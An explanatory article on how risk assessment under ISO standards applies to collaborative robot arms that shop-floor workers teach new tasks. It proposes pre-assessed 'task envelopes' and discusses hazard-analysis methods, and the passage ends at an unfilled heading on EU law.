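# Assuring the safety of robots that non-experts teach new tasks after deployment

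## Robot risk assessment and robot teaching: the basics

An industrial robot is a programmable arm that carries a tool, such as a gripper or a welding torch, to move parts or work on them. Traditionally, the arm runs behind a fence and a trained programmer sets up its movements. Newer arms can share a bench with people, and some can learn a job from the worker who has been doing it by hand. Before any robot goes into use, safety standards call for a risk assessment, in which somebody works out what the arm will do, with which tool, on which parts and near whom, and then reduces the resulting dangers. When workers teach a robot a new job on the shop floor, they do so after that assessment, and they usually have no training in safety engineering. Safety assurance here means having good grounds to believe that the robot will not injure anyone while it learns the new job or afterwards.

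Suppose an assembler in a workshop works next to a small robot arm with no fence between them. The assembler first teaches the arm to pick rounded plastic housings out of a bin and set them in a fixture that holds each one still during assembly. The firm that installed the arm assessed the risks of this job beforehand. Some months later, the assembler teaches the arm to move metal brackets with sharp edges.

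### Assessing the risk before the robot starts work

The general method of risk assessment comes from ISO 12100, a standard for all machinery from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2010). *Risk Assessment and Risk Reduction for Machinery* (2025), a white paper from the sensor maker SICK, explains that the method has two stages. In the analysis, the assessor sets the limits of the machine, identifies its hazards and estimates the risk from each one. In the evaluation, the assessor decides whether that risk is acceptable. If it is not, the designer changes something and the assessor repeats the process.

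The limits describe the machine and how people will use it. ISO's draft revision of the standard divides them into limits of use, space and time, plus a category for any others. For the housings, the use limits would cover the type of part, the gripper and the assembler's own work at the fixture. The space limits would cover the reach of the arm and the walkway behind it, and the time limits would cover things like gripper pad wear. According to Kjellén and Albrechtsen, the purpose of this step is to get to know the machinery and describe it in a way that makes the rest of the assessment possible. The later steps depend on that description because nobody will look for the hazards of a part it leaves out.

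A hazard is a potential source of injury, such as a moving arm or a pinch point. According to the American standards body ANSI, hazard identification under ISO 12100 covers both permanent hazards and reasonably foreseeable ones that can appear unexpectedly. American robot assessors identify hazards task by task. In the robotics chapter of its Technical Manual, the US workplace safety agency OSHA has the assessment team list everything workers do near the robot, including cleaning, repairs, likely misuse and even changing an overhead lamp. The team then lists the hazards of each task, such as crushing, cutting, electric shock and heat. The assessment is therefore built from pairs of one task and one hazard, and a new task requires new pairs.

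For each pair, the team judges how severe the injury could be, how often or how long the person is exposed, and whether the person could notice and avoid the danger. A lookup table converts these judgements into a risk level, which determines how dependable the safety functions must be. A safety function is a control function, such as a monitored speed limit, that reduces a risk and whose failure would increase it.

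Risk reduction follows a set order. The designer first tries to deal with the hazard in the design itself, for example by rounding the gripper's fingers or choosing an arm with too little power to do harm. Safeguards come next, such as fences, or scanners that stop the arm when somebody steps close. Information comes last, in the form of warning signs, written procedures and training. The measures are in this order because the later ones depend more on the person at risk. A rounded edge protects even somebody who has read nothing. Under OSHA's guidance, information should not be the main protection when the initial risk is medium or higher. The team then compares the dependability of the safety functions with what the task requires, and revises the measures until the safety functions are dependable enough.

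One row of the assessment for the housings might look like this. The judgements are illustrative, and a real team would make its own at the bench.

| Step | Entry for the housings |
|---|---|
| Limits | One arm, one gripper, one type of rounded plastic housing, one bin, one fixture |
| Task | The assembler straightens a housing in the fixture while the arm brings the next one |
| Hazard | The gripper, or the housing in it, traps the assembler's fingers against the fixture |
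| Severity | Moderate: bruised or pinched fingers |
| Exposure | High: many times in every shift |
| Avoidance | Likely at low speed, though harder once the fingers touch the fixture |
| Initial risk | Medium |
| Reduction by design | Rounded edges on the gripper and the fixture |
| Reduction by safeguards | Monitored limits on speed and contact force |
| Reduction by information | Markings that show the reach of the arm; training |
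| Evaluation | Low remaining risk, provided that measured force and pressure at the fixture stay below the limits for fingers |

The severity entry depends on the shape of the part. A rounded housing spreads the force of a squeeze over the skin, but the edge of a bracket could cut with the same force. *Orienting safety assurance with outcomes of hazard analysis and risk assessment* (Chemweno, Pintelon and Decre), a review of safety measures for robots that work closely with people, observes that control methods for avoiding collisions often overlook hazards such as protrusions on the workpiece. It also finds that published studies often leave unclear how designers get from a hazard analysis to the safeguards they choose. In the research literature at least, that step is weaker than the standards assume.

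### Who does what

The robot manufacturer makes the arm safe as a component and supplies the information that others need to operate and maintain it. The arm has no task until the integrator turns it into a robot application, which under ISO 10218-2:2025, the international standard for robot integration, means the robot with its tool, workpieces, task program and supporting equipment. Under OSHA's division of duties, the integrator must complete and document the risk assessment before commissioning and give the employer the results. Each application needs its own assessment, even where the equipment is identical, because the parts, path or surroundings may differ. For example, one arm may be beside a wall and another beside a walkway.

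The employer is responsible for a safe workplace, so it cannot rely on the integrator's assurance alone. OSHA wants a formal check that every measure in the risk assessment is in place and works, followed by periodic tests. These include testing how well the robot stops and checking whether anybody has altered the safety settings. Any change to the application calls for a review of the assessment. Nobody should start a hazardous task until the team has validated the assessment for that task and the employer has trained the workers on its contents. An employer that integrates robots in-house also takes on the integrator's duties, which is important for a workshop that often gives its robot arm new tasks.

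OSHA recommends that affected workers take part in the assessment, partly because they know the job. In its chapter, however, the operator works with the robot and a trained programmer teaches it, typically by moving it with a portable control called a teach pendant. This division of labour is older than most of the teaching methods now available. The chapter dates from September 2021, according to OSHA's *Robotics* web page, and OSHA notes elsewhere that the American standard behind it is the national adoption of the 2011 edition of ISO 10218.

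### Ways of teaching a robot

In learning from demonstration, a person teaches a robot by showing it a task instead of writing a program. The most direct way is to guide the robot's arm by hand. The assembler moves the gripper to the bin, closes it on a housing and moves it to the fixture while the controller records the movement.

With remote control, also called teleoperation, the teacher drives the arm from a distance. MIT Technology Review's *These AI hotshots plan to reboot manufacturing by jumping inside robots* described a plan by Embodied Intelligence, a start-up founded by the Berkeley professor Pieter Abbeel and several of his students, to have people in virtual-reality goggles train factory robots. Teleoperated training usually takes "thousands of hours of tele-operation", according to the Cornell researcher Choudhury in *Robots can now learn from humans by watching 'how-to' videos*.

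Choudhury's group is working to get around this by letting the robot learn from video of a person. Given a single video of somebody carrying a mug from a counter to a sink, the group's system, RHyME, searches a bank of earlier videos for similar actions, such as grasping a cup, and draws on them for the new task. According to Robohub's *Robot see, robot do*, RHyME needs 30 minutes of robot data and raised task success in the laboratory by more than 50% over earlier methods. The University of Illinois' *Watch and learn* describes how researchers used 3D video of people to teach robots to handle tools such as hammers.

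People can also teach robots with words. The company Mbodi AI advertises that anyone can teach an industrial robot new skills within minutes by talking to it, though this is a marketing claim and not a test result. USC Viterbi's *Robots, Meet Your New Teacher* (2025) describes a research system, ReWiND, that uses language to guide learning without new demonstrations of the task. The robot learns by practising movements that no person has shown it, and it receives feedback every time its motors move.

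Teaching can also continue after deployment. In Sirius, the framework presented in *Robot Learning on the Job* (2023), the robot keeps learning while it works. It makes most of the decisions where it is reliable, and people monitor it and intervene where it is not.

### Replaying a path and learning a policy

The assessment depends more on what the robot stores than on how the worker conveys it. In simple replay, the controller records a series of positions and later drives the arm through them in the same order. OSHA's glossary defines "teach" in this sense. If a housing lies three centimetres from its position during teaching, the gripper misses it. That makes replay clumsy, but an assessor can watch the whole movement and know, barring faults, what the arm will do next time, as long as the parts and surroundings stay the same.

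Newer systems learn a policy, which MIT's *Robotic helper making mistakes?* describes as a set of rules that a robot follows to complete an action. The policy turns what the robot senses at each moment into what it does next. If a housing is three centimetres from its old place, the policy produces a new path to it, but nobody demonstrated that path and no assessor has seen it.

*SymSkill* (Shao, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) shows how much a robot can do after very little teaching. The paper, from the Figueroa Robotics Lab at the University of Pennsylvania, won the award for best conference paper at ICRA 2026, a major robotics conference. The researchers recorded about five minutes of "play", in which a person used a hand-held gripper to move a banana, a block, a pan lid and other objects without rehearsing any set task. Motion capture tracked the objects and a webcam filmed them. From this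 recording, the system extracted 11 reusable steps, such as taking the lid off the pan. Each step combines a starting condition, an expected effect and a movement skill. When somebody specifies a goal, a planner searches for a chain of steps to reach it. A real robot arm performed tasks of 12 steps this way.

The part of each skill that governs position is a formula for velocity:

v = Σₖ γₖ(x) Aₖ (x − g)

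Here x is the gripper's current position relative to the object relevant to the step, and g is the target. Each matrix Aₖ describes a simple motion that fits part of the demonstrations, and the weight γₖ(x) sets how much that motion counts at x. The fitting procedure constrains the matrices so that, in the mathematical model, every path ends at the target. The formula gives a movement from any starting position, including ones the demonstrator never visited. If the object shifts, the whole pattern of movement shifts with it.

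That guarantee covers where the gripper ends up, but little of what the arm might hit on the way. In a kitchen simulation, with five to ten demonstrations per task, SymSkill succeeded in 85% of trials across 12 single-step tasks, but moving an item from the counter to the stove worked in only two trials out of ten. Shao and colleagues trace the failures mainly to picking and placing, where the simulator sometimes supplied too tall a container, such as a salad bowl, and the arm ran into it while carrying the item. SymSkill steers around obstacles but exempts the object that the gripper is approaching, which may be why the arm hit the bowl. At a shared bench, the arm could similarly hit a hand resting on the fixture.

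Even with familiar objects, the robot's movements can vary. When a grasp fails, the system picks a new target pose at random from the range it has learned and tries again. It also learned an unintended rule that it would take an item from one plate only if another container held an item, because this was true in every demonstration. The method's scope is limited because the experiments involve rigid objects whose position and orientation the system can track, as Shao explains in IEEE RAS's *Yifei Simon Shao on SymSkill and Long-Horizon Robot Manipulation*.

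Robots that workers can teach have now reached factories. Reimagine Robotics, which former members of Google DeepMind's robotics team founded in 2025, markets robots that a worker teaches by demonstrating a task, watching the robot try it and correcting it on the spot. The Robot Report's *Reimagine Robotics emerges from stealth with robots that ‘learn on the job’* (2026) describes two deployments. At a maker of made-to-order plastics, the company trained its robots to tend 3D printers overnight, removing print beds, working latches and pressing controls. At a site that recovers materials from old hard drives, it built a three-robot disassembly cell with the process engineers, and says it cut the time to prototype and test a new behaviour from about a day to about ten minutes. A risk assessment in which a team lists the tasks, debates the hazards and signs the result takes much longer than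 that.

These statements are the company's own and include no success rates. The most important detail for safety is that the plastics firm's own staff then used the platform to automate washing, curing and drying as well. Depending on the process, these stages can involve solvents, ultraviolet light or heat, which removing a print bed does not. Neither The Robot Report nor Evertiq's *Reimagine Robotics goes public with robots that ‘learn on the job’* (2026) mentions who, if anyone, assessed the added tasks.

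## Why teaching a robot after deployment undermines its risk assessment

The plastics firm's staff taught their robots to wash and cure parts, in addition to the jobs the supplier had set up. More than ten years earlier, Eder, Harper and Leonards (2014) had argued in *Towards the Safety of Human-in-the-Loop Robotics* that assessing risk task by task appears to be "inherently at odds" with teaching robots new tasks on the fly.

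### The argument of 2014

A fence makes the assessor's work fairly simple, because what the arm is doing matters much less if nobody can reach it while it moves. Eder and colleagues observe that it is usually much easier to show that people are kept apart from a robot than to show that the robot's own technology is safe. A shared bench has no such barrier, so the assessor has to examine the task itself.

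The three researchers had in mind a forthcoming ISO document, the technical specification ISO/TS 15066, which gives guidance on robots that share a workspace with people. Their argument can be set out in four steps:

1. The assessor needs the hardware, the software, the workplace and the task in finished form before the robot goes into use.
2. The method assumes that the assessor can predict and counter every hazardous condition in advance.
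3. An operator who teaches the robot on the fly identifies and defines the task after the robot has gone into use.
4. Therefore, somebody must assure the safety of each newly learned task, and of the learning process as well.

The conclusion also assumes that a taught task should protect people as well as a programmed one does, which few would dispute. The conclusion covers the learning process because the teacher may be within reach of an arm that has not yet learned the task, and some learning methods involve trying bad actions as well as good ones.

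Even if the assembler moves a housing safely during a demonstration, the robot may learn a different movement, and a safety assessment of the demonstration might not hold for it. Eder and colleagues cite a 1997 experiment by Atkeson and Schaal in which a robot learned from a person how to swing up a pendulum. The robot's hand moved quite differently from the person's because the two hands differed in structure and grip.

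The conclusion also does not mean that assuring a task always requires a complete new assessment by an expert. The paper suggests building safety into the learning algorithms and doing part of the assurance while the robot is working.

### What the specification required

Eder and colleagues expected ISO to release its specification, *Robots and robotic devices — Collaborative robots*, in 2014, but it came out in February 2016. A committee with members from 24 countries had begun work on it in 2010, according to the trade-press report *ISO issues guidance on using collaborative robots safely*.

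Its clauses on risk assessment effectively require a task "in finished form", though they do not use that phrase. The integrator must identify and document the tasks in consultation with the user. The integrator must also consider sharp edges and protrusions on the workpiece, the chance that the gripper loses it, the position of the fixtures, which parts of the body the robot could touch, and whether a contact would clamp the body part or only bump it. The integrator cannot complete this assessment until someone has chosen the workpiece.

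The 2014 paper overstates how much the published text requires the integrator to foresee. The integrator has to identify "all reasonably foreseeable task and hazard combinations", which is much less than every hazardous condition. This makes the integrator's job feasible, but it does not help much with a teachable robot. A firm that sells an arm on the promise that anyone can teach it can hardly call new tasks unforeseeable, but it cannot foresee which tasks they will be. The integrator in the workshop might have expected other plastic parts, and perhaps some metal ones, but could not have guessed the edge of this bracket or where the assembler would put the bin.

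The 2016 ISO specification also partly covers the act of programming. A robot programmer normally holds an enabling device, a switch that must stay pressed for the arm to move. ISO allows a collaborative robot without one if limits on speed, force or range serve the same purpose. Those limits must then always stay active, at a level that gives enough protection during programming and troubleshooting. The specification therefore gives the teacher some protection during the lesson, but it does less to make the taught task safe, because it relies on the integrator's assessment for that.

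### The task as part of the machine

ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025), the current edition of ISO 10218-2, incorporates most of the requirements of TS 15066. ISO still lists TS 15066 as published, and Nelson Shea (2025), in *Warning! Explicit Content*, expects it to become a separate standard. Nelson Shea works for the robot maker Universal Robots and leads the ISO working group responsible for the revision.

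The 2011 edition dealt mainly with the robot system, meaning the robot, its tool and the equipment around them. The 2025 edition covers the whole robot application, which adds the workpieces and the task program. According to Nelson Shea, the older edition already implied that the risk assessment covered the workpieces and the intended use. The integrator's duty to assess them is therefore not entirely new, but the 2025 edition makes it explicit.

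ISO has also dropped the term "collaborative robot". Under the new edition, integrators can validate an application as collaborative, but not a robot, so no arm can leave the factory already approved to carry any load beside people. ISO explains in its introduction that the danger depends on the load, since a small, hot metal bolt can do harm while a large box of paper tissues is harmless.

The new edition also ties the details of the assessment to the task. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the two editions clause by clause. The list of tasks that the integrator must consider has grown from 10 to 22 and now includes changes to the application. Where the design relies on limiting force, the integrator must measure the force and pressure of possible contacts. The instruction handbook must then state the contact areas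 and the effective masses, meaning how much of the moving mass a person would feel in a collision. These figures describe particular parts on particular paths.

When the assembler teaches the arm to move brackets, the workpiece and the task program both change, so by ISO's definition the application is no longer the one the integrator validated. Retraining a learned policy would presumably change the application too, because the policy serves as the task program. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learned robot control, similarly distinguishes between tests of a policy, or of software that filters its commands, which provide evidence about a component, and conformity with the standards, which depends on the whole system under its operating conditions.

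None of this forbids teaching, since ISO's definition of an industrial robot includes the word "reprogrammable" and counts the means of teaching as part of the robot. The standard is also voluntary, although EU law has its own rules for machines that learn. But an operator could exceed the standard's limits without knowing. For example, it does not cover the hazards of handling acids or molten metal, so an assessment that only followed the standard would not address the danger if an assembler taught the arm to carry an open tray of acid.

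### First reply: operators have always reprogrammed robots

An experienced robot user might object that people, some with little training, have been changing robot programs on the shop floor for decades. In *Hiding task-oriented programming complexity* (2023), machine-tool operators and a production engineer, none of whom had programmed a robot before, programmed an arm to load and unload a machine and then changed the positions where it released the parts. *A Survey on End-User Robot Programming* (2021) describes a field of research that aims to let people without robotics experience customise robots.

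This reply is right that the conflict predates machine learning. Any change to the task can make a risk assessment out of date, and safety bodies have long had a procedure for this. OSHA calls for a review after any change to the application. DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), guidance from the German accident insurers, lists changes of program and parts among the reasons contact forces and pressures may have changed, and recommends measuring them again. Robot makers agree on the principle. Universal Robots' *New ISO Technical Specification Is Another Positive Step* points out that the same robot could be welding one day and moving parts with a soft suction cup the next, so each application needs its own risk assessment.

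The established procedure after a robot is changed is to reassess its risks, which is close to what Eder and colleagues conclude. The problem is therefore old, but it remains unclear how anyone can follow this procedure when the person changing the robot is not a programmer and changes it often.

A programmer may have built safety into the robot's path. *Safety in Human-Robot-Collaboration* (Markis, Montenegro and colleagues, 2017) describes a pilot cell at TU Vienna where a small arm takes bodywork parts for a model truck out of a container and sets them in a fixture for a worker to screw together. The arm follows vertical paths to avoid creating shear points, where a moving part passes close to a fixed one and could catch a finger. DGUV similarly recommends turning the edged side of a load away from the operator during travel and keeping large movements away from sensitive parts of the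 body. An assembler who does not know the reason for such a path may see it as a detour and guide the arm straight across the bench, which would remove a protective measure without changing any safety setting.

The pace of change is also a problem. DGUV suggests inspecting collaborative systems yearly, with extra measurements after changes, whereas Reimagine Robotics advertises new behaviours within minutes. Bdiwi, Al Naser and colleagues, in *Towards safety4.0*, warn that conventional risk assessment may not suit small firms with varied products and changing production lines. The problem affects conventional programs too. Hader, Tekin and Schlund (2026), in *Continuous Integration and Deployment in Manufacturing Process Design*, propose running automated safety and security tests on the shop floor whenever a program is updated, a practice borrowed from software development.

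### Second reply: a manufacturer can assess a range of uses

A risk assessment can cover more than a single part and a single path. An integrator could assess every rounded plastic part up to a certain weight, moved within a certain area at up to a certain speed. The assessment would then cover any new housing that fits this description, including one that hasn't been designed yet.

*A method to enhance the flexibility of collaborative human-robot workspaces* develops this idea within the rules of TS 15066. Experts analyse the foreseeable tasks in depth when the robot is first set up. An expert system (software that applies rules supplied by specialists) and mathematical models then evaluate later changes automatically. According to the paper, this lets people who are not safety experts modify tasks without adding risk.

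This is a serious objection to the first step of the 2014 argument. The assessor needs a complete set of limits but can leave the task open within them. A newly learned task therefore sometimes needs only a check that it falls within the old assessment, instead of a new one.

The reply works best for quantities that have a clear worst case. If the arm is safe with the heaviest part at the highest speed, it should normally be safe with a lighter part at a lower speed along the same path. The places where fingers could get trapped can't be ranked this way. A path 20 centimetres above the bench may leave room for a hand, while a lower one could pin the hand against the fixture and a higher one could bring the gripper level with somebody's face. The integrator would therefore have to limit where the arm may go, as well as its speed and load.

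A person or the system also has to detect when a new task falls outside the range. The gripper will close on the brackets even though they are not rounded plastic parts. In the Vienna cell, the program monitored the gripping force to detect incorrect objects, but Markis and colleagues note that this check was not safety-rated. Under DGUV's guidance, anyone measuring contact forces must ignore limits that are not safety functions, or assume the worst case. A check on the workpiece would have to meet a similar standard before an assessor could rely on it to keep brackets out. The operator could check instead, but the protection would then depend on the operator knowing the limits and remembering them during a shift.

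### Third reply: force and speed limits do not depend on the task

The third reply relies on the arm's safety functions. A monitored speed limit works the same way for taught and programmed movements, and the force a finger can bear does not depend on the robot's task. TS 15066 requires a password or similar protection against unauthorised changes to the safety settings, so the assembler should not be able to raise a limit by accident during a lesson. If the lesson goes badly, the arm may make the wrong movement, but it will still move slowly and without much force.

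That is worth a great deal, because it limits the harm from mistakes that nobody predicted. However, a limit that is the same for every task does not mean that every task stays within it. The difference is clearest with pressure, which is force divided by the area of contact:

p = F / A

As an illustration, suppose the arm traps a fingertip with a force of 100 newtons. The average pressure is 50 newtons per square centimetre if a rounded housing spreads the force over 2 square centimetres of skin, but 1,000 newtons per square centimetre if the edge of a bracket concentrates it on 0.1 square centimetres. Because the force is the same in both cases, a controller that monitors only force would not distinguish between them.

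DGUV accepts force monitoring as a way to monitor pressure too, but only when the assessor accounts for the edges of the surfaces involved. It also requires the application to meet both the force and pressure limits. DGUV says the decisive case in most applications is clamping of the hand or lower arm, where the edges of tools and workpieces usually make pressure the critical value. The bracket therefore changes the input that matters most in the most common kind of accident.

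A heavier part hits harder at the same speed. DGUV considers large, angular and heavy workpieces unsuited to robots that rely on limiting force. The path matters because different parts of the body tolerate different loads, and the eyes and larynx must never become points of contact. Some hazards, such as a hot bolt or a splash of solvent, depend little on how hard the arm pushes.

The safety limits are also not always as fixed as the reply implies. DGUV notes that users have to change them when they make modifications such as adding a program for a new part. An employer could forbid changes to the limits and keep one cautious setting for every job. That would slow the arm on jobs that could safely run faster, and the setting might still be too high for a sharp edge.

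### What each way of teaching can change

After the three replies, only a practical question remains from the 2014 argument. The risk assessment covers a new task if everything it relied on is still true, and somebody has to check this. How hard the check is depends partly on how the operator teaches the robot. The table assumes that nobody has locked any of the inputs in advance, and that every method except hand guiding trains a policy.

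| Input | Hand guiding with replay | Remote control | Video of a person | Spoken or written instruction | Corrections during work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path | Changes once, then stays fixed | Changes, and varies with the position of the part | Changes, and differs from the person's movement | Changes, possibly with no demonstration to compare | Can shift with each update |
| Workpiece | Any part that the gripper can hold | Any part that the gripper can hold | May extend to objects that look similar | One word can switch to another part | May extend to parts that the robot used to fail on |
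| Tool | Only if somebody swaps it | Only if somebody swaps it | Can change if the robot can pick up tools | Can change if the robot can pick up tools | Seldom changes |
| Payload | Changes with the part or tool | Changes with the part or tool | Changes with the part or tool | Changes with the part or tool | Changes only if the robot starts handling other parts |
| Contact points | New, but an assessor can list them | New, and they vary with the path | New, and they vary with the path | New, and hard to list before a trial run | Can shift with each update |
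| People nearby | The teacher is touching the arm | The teacher may not see who is near the arm | The video may not show who works near the robot | The speaker may be somewhere else | The operator steps in during production |

All of these methods can change the path and the contact points, so an assessment that depends on either needs at least a check after almost any lesson. Hand guiding with replay is the easiest to check, because the path is fixed and the assessor can measure the force at its tightest spots. When a policy generates the path, a single run shows only one of many possible movements.

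With the other methods, the employer can require a check when the task changes, but a robot that keeps adjusting its policy in response to corrections during work may have no recognisable moment of change. Each correction might seem too small to report, even if together they take the gripper somewhere the integrator never considered.

The bottom row of the table covers people during the lesson. Whichever method is used, the robot can also end up doing the taught task at a different part of the bench, for example beside the walkway, where passers-by have had no training with the robot.

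### The bracket in the risk assessment

For the workshop, the comparison below assumes that the assembler kept the same gripper, speed limit and force limit, and put the bin and fixture in roughly the same positions. As before, the judgements are illustrative.

| Step | Entry for the housings | What the bracket does to it | Does the entry still hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits | One type of rounded plastic housing, one bin, one fixture | The part is metal, with sharp edges, and needs a different fixture | No |
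| Task | The assembler straightens a housing while the arm brings the next one | The assembler does the same with a bracket | In outline |
| Hazard | The gripper or the housing traps fingers against the fixture | The bracket can also cut, with or without trapping | No, it is incomplete |
| Severity | Moderate: bruised or pinched fingers | Serious: a deep cut | No |
| Exposure | High: many times in every shift | The rhythm of the work is the same | Yes |
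| Avoidance | Likely at low speed, though harder once the fingers touch the fixture | An edge can cut before the hand pulls back | Doubtful |
| Initial risk | Medium | High | No |
| Reduction by design | Rounded edges on the gripper and the fixture | The edge of the bracket sticks out beyond the gripper | Not enough |
| Reduction by safeguards | Monitored limits on speed and contact force | The functions work, but the force setting assumed a rounded part | The setting does not |
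| Reduction by information | Markings that show the reach of the arm; training | The reach is the same, but the training did not cover sharp parts | In part |
| Evaluation | Low remaining risk, provided that force and pressure stay below the limits for fingers | Nobody has measured the pressure at the edge | No |

Only the exposure score carries over unchanged from the housing to the bracket. The scale used by Markis and colleagues gives the highest exposure score, five, to anything that happens more than once an hour, so both parts would score five. The bracket undermines the assessment most through severity, which the same scale rates from zero, for no harm, to four, for irreversible injury or death. In their worked example from the Vienna cell, a collision risk starts with a score of 30. A technical safeguard reduces it to 10, and organisational measures reduce it to 8. The workshop's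 integrator could have done a similar calculation for the housings, but the reduction would apply to the bracket only if the safeguard worked as well for the bracket as it did for the housing.

The equipment in the workshop still works, the arm keeps to its speed and force limits, and the assembler may have taught the new job well. An integrator who knew about the brackets could probably make the job safe, perhaps by having the edges blunted, fitting a gripper that covers them, or adding a scanner that stops the arm when a hand comes near. Gloves and a warning would not be enough as the main protection at this level of risk. But the assembler has little reason to call the integrator, because the arm moves the brackets as smoothly as it moved the housings.

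## Deciding before deployment what may be taught

The integrator can write down in advance which tasks the assessment covers and set up the arm to block the rest, which gives the assembler a reason to call. This boundary is called a task envelope, the range of objects, tools, places, speeds and people that is assessed before the robot goes into use and within which an operator may teach new tasks.

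### Assessing a class of tasks

To assess an envelope, the integrator writes the limits of the application as ranges. "One type of rounded plastic housing" might become "any rigid plastic part under 400 grams with no sharp edges". For each hazard, the integrator then looks for the permitted task that would make it worst, designs the protective measures for that task and tests them on it. If E is the set of permitted tasks, r_h(t) is the risk that remains from hazard h during task t, and a_h is the acceptable level, the integrator has to show that

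max r_h(t) ≤ a_h, taken over every task t in E, for each hazard h.

The most dangerous task usually differs from one hazard to the next. The heaviest part causes the worst collision, but the thinnest concentrates the force of a squeeze on the smallest area of skin, and the longest reaches a bystander first. An integrator who tests only the heaviest part may miss the other two dangers.

The choices also multiply. Three grippers, four bin positions and two fixtures make 24 arrangements, and one more option of each makes 60. Nobody will measure force and pressure in all of them. The integrator has to argue that some arrangements cannot be worse than one already measured, or remove options. Places where fingers can get trapped have no clear worst case, so removing options is often the only choice there.

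### What the envelope has to specify

Mass is the easiest property of an object to limit, since a scale can measure it. The integrator can limit sharp edges by setting a minimum radius or listing the permitted part numbers. A list is less flexible, but it means the assembler does not have to judge whether an edge is sharp. Temperature matters if parts come straight from a moulding press or an oven. Contents are the hardest to check, because an open bottle of solvent looks like an open bottle of water and weighs nearly the same.

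The tools need limits too, including how hard each gripper may close. A robot that learns from video might copy a person who picks up a knife, so the envelope should treat any object the arm picks up and uses on something else as a tool.

The movement space has to account for the part as well as the gripper. If the controller tracks only the gripper, a 30-centimetre strip can stick out into the walkway while the gripper stays inside its boundary. Speed limits can vary by zone, with a lower limit near the fixture, where the assembler's hands are.

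The integrator also needs to specify in the envelope who may be nearby. In the assessment for the housings, the score for avoiding injury was based on somebody who knew the arm. A visitor or night cleaner does not know it, so the integrator could restrict taught tasks to a bench that only trained staff use, or fit a scanner that stops the arm when anyone else approaches.

Each of these limits needs a check that works at the bench, because otherwise it cannot be enforced. The most dependable checks are physical, such as a fixture that accepts only one shape of part. The arm's safety functions can enforce limits on speed and space. A code on the bin can identify the part, and a scale can confirm it. A camera with a learned recogniser can recognise parts that nobody has listed, but its errors are harder to predict. Whatever the check, the arm should not handle a part it cannot identify, because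 nobody has assessed an unknown part.

The teaching method affects how early the arm can refuse a task. When the assembler says "now do the brackets", the software can reject the request before anything moves. In a hand-guided lesson, nobody names the part, so the arm has to identify it from the bin or the scale.

### Finding hazards that do not belong to any one task

The integrator can look for the worst permitted task only after identifying the hazards, and the usual methods find hazards by going through the robot's job. In *Environmental Hazard Analysis* (2014), Dogramadzi, Giannaccini and colleagues at Bristol Robotics Laboratory examined what this approach leaves out for autonomous mobile robots. They distinguish a robot's mission, the job its designers had in mind, from its "non-mission interactions" with everything else around it, and suggest that these interactions may make up most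 of what such a robot has to do.

Dogramadzi and colleagues give the example of the RobuWalker, a robot that helps people stand up and walk. It can drive itself across a room to a seated person who calls it. Its published hazard analysis covered normal operation but recorded no hazards from unrelated things that might be in the robot's way. They found the same gap in a HAZOP study of a therapeutic robot for disabled children. In HAZOP, a team applies guide words such as "more", "less" and "reverse" to each part of a design and asks what would follow. They suggest that one reason for such gaps is that developers had tested personal robots only in mock homes, after removing most of the hazards of a real one.

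Their alternative, the environmental survey, is an early-stage hazard analysis with its own guide words for non-mission interactions. In the workshop, a team might ask what happens if the arm meets a trailing sleeve, a parked trolley or a screwdriver left on the bench. The survey suits a task envelope well because the sleeve and the trolley are there whatever the assembler teaches, so much of the survey remains valid for tasks nobody has thought of yet.

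The group tried the survey in several small trials at the laboratory in 2011 and 2012. These trials are weak support for using it in a factory, although an arm fixed to a bench encounters fewer unexpected situations than a robot that moves around a building. The researchers accept that no method can guarantee a complete list of hazards. A systematic method can supply the logical types of hazard, but engineers have to work out the actual events from knowledge and intuition.

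*Safety Assessment Review of a Dressing Assistance Robot* (2021), from the University of the West of England, assesses a robot whose user is neither an engineer nor a trained operator. A two-armed Baxter robot helps somebody put on a jacket or a surgical gown. It asks for consent, finds and grasps the garment, positions it for the person to put on, and finishes when the person confirms by voice. The researchers analysed the robot's operation with the SHARD method and the person's actions with STPA. One researcher identified the hazards and another judged the methods' shortcomings, to keep the two judgements independent.

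SHARD (Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design) is a version of HAZOP for software. The analyst takes each piece of information that passes between parts of the system and asks what would happen if it were missing, arrived when it should not, came early or late, or had the wrong value. In the workshop, for example, the bin reader sends the part type to the controller. If that value is wrong, the arm treats a bracket as a housing.

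STPA (Systems Theoretic Process Analysis) starts by identifying the accidents to prevent and who or what controls the machine. For each command, the analyst asks whether harm could result if nobody gives it, if somebody gives it in the wrong situation or at the wrong time, or if it stops too soon or lasts too long. The assembler's command to start a taught task is safe with a housing in the gripper but unsafe with a bracket. No component has failed when the gripper holds a bracket, so a method that looks only for failures could miss this hazard.

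Neither method is a complete answer. The literature surveyed in *Safety Assessment Review of a Dressing Assistance Robot* reports that HAZOP has limits in systems whose parts depend heavily on one another, and that STPA looks beyond physical failures but still needs an engineer's expertise and can take more work. The paper's review found no technique that comprehensively covers physically assistive robots in complex, unpredictable settings. Its dressing scenario also had to be simpler than real life, so it assumed that the person would follow the set sequence and left out some possible robot errors. An analysis of teaching has the same weakness if it assumes that the assembler will teach in the expected order.

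The dressing robot can also cause harm when it refuses a task. Standards often recommend an emergency stop, but stopping halfway could hurt somebody whose arm is in a sleeve or who is leaning on the robot for balance. An industrial arm that stops while it is pressing a finger against the fixture may keep the finger trapped. The integrator therefore has to assess what the arm does when it refuses a task as well as when it accepts one.

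### How wide to make it

A narrow range of teachable tasks is easier to assess because it needs fewer measurements, and it lets the integrator set speeds and forces that suit the few permitted parts. With a wide range, using a single group of settings would slow every job to the speed required for the slowest part.

A narrow envelope can let through more unassessed tasks than a wide one, because more tasks fall outside it and the check at the boundary will miss some of them. Suppose, for illustration, that a workshop wants to teach 300 new tasks in a year and that the check misses 5% of the tasks that should fail it. An envelope that covers 40% of the tasks leaves 180 outside, of which about nine get through, while one that covers 90% leaves 30 outside, of which one or two get through. A task just outside a narrow envelope may well be harmless, but frequent refusals also give people a reason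 to get around the check, for example by putting a different label on the bin.

The envelope should therefore be as wide as the integrator can measure and the arm can check. If the arm cannot measure temperature, for example, the envelope should admit only listed parts from a place where nothing is hot. An integrator can also write two or three envelopes, each with its own settings, so that the arm can move light, rounded parts faster than edged ones. This adds a hazard, because somebody may select the wrong envelope, so the selection also needs a check.

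### What EU law requires of machines that learn

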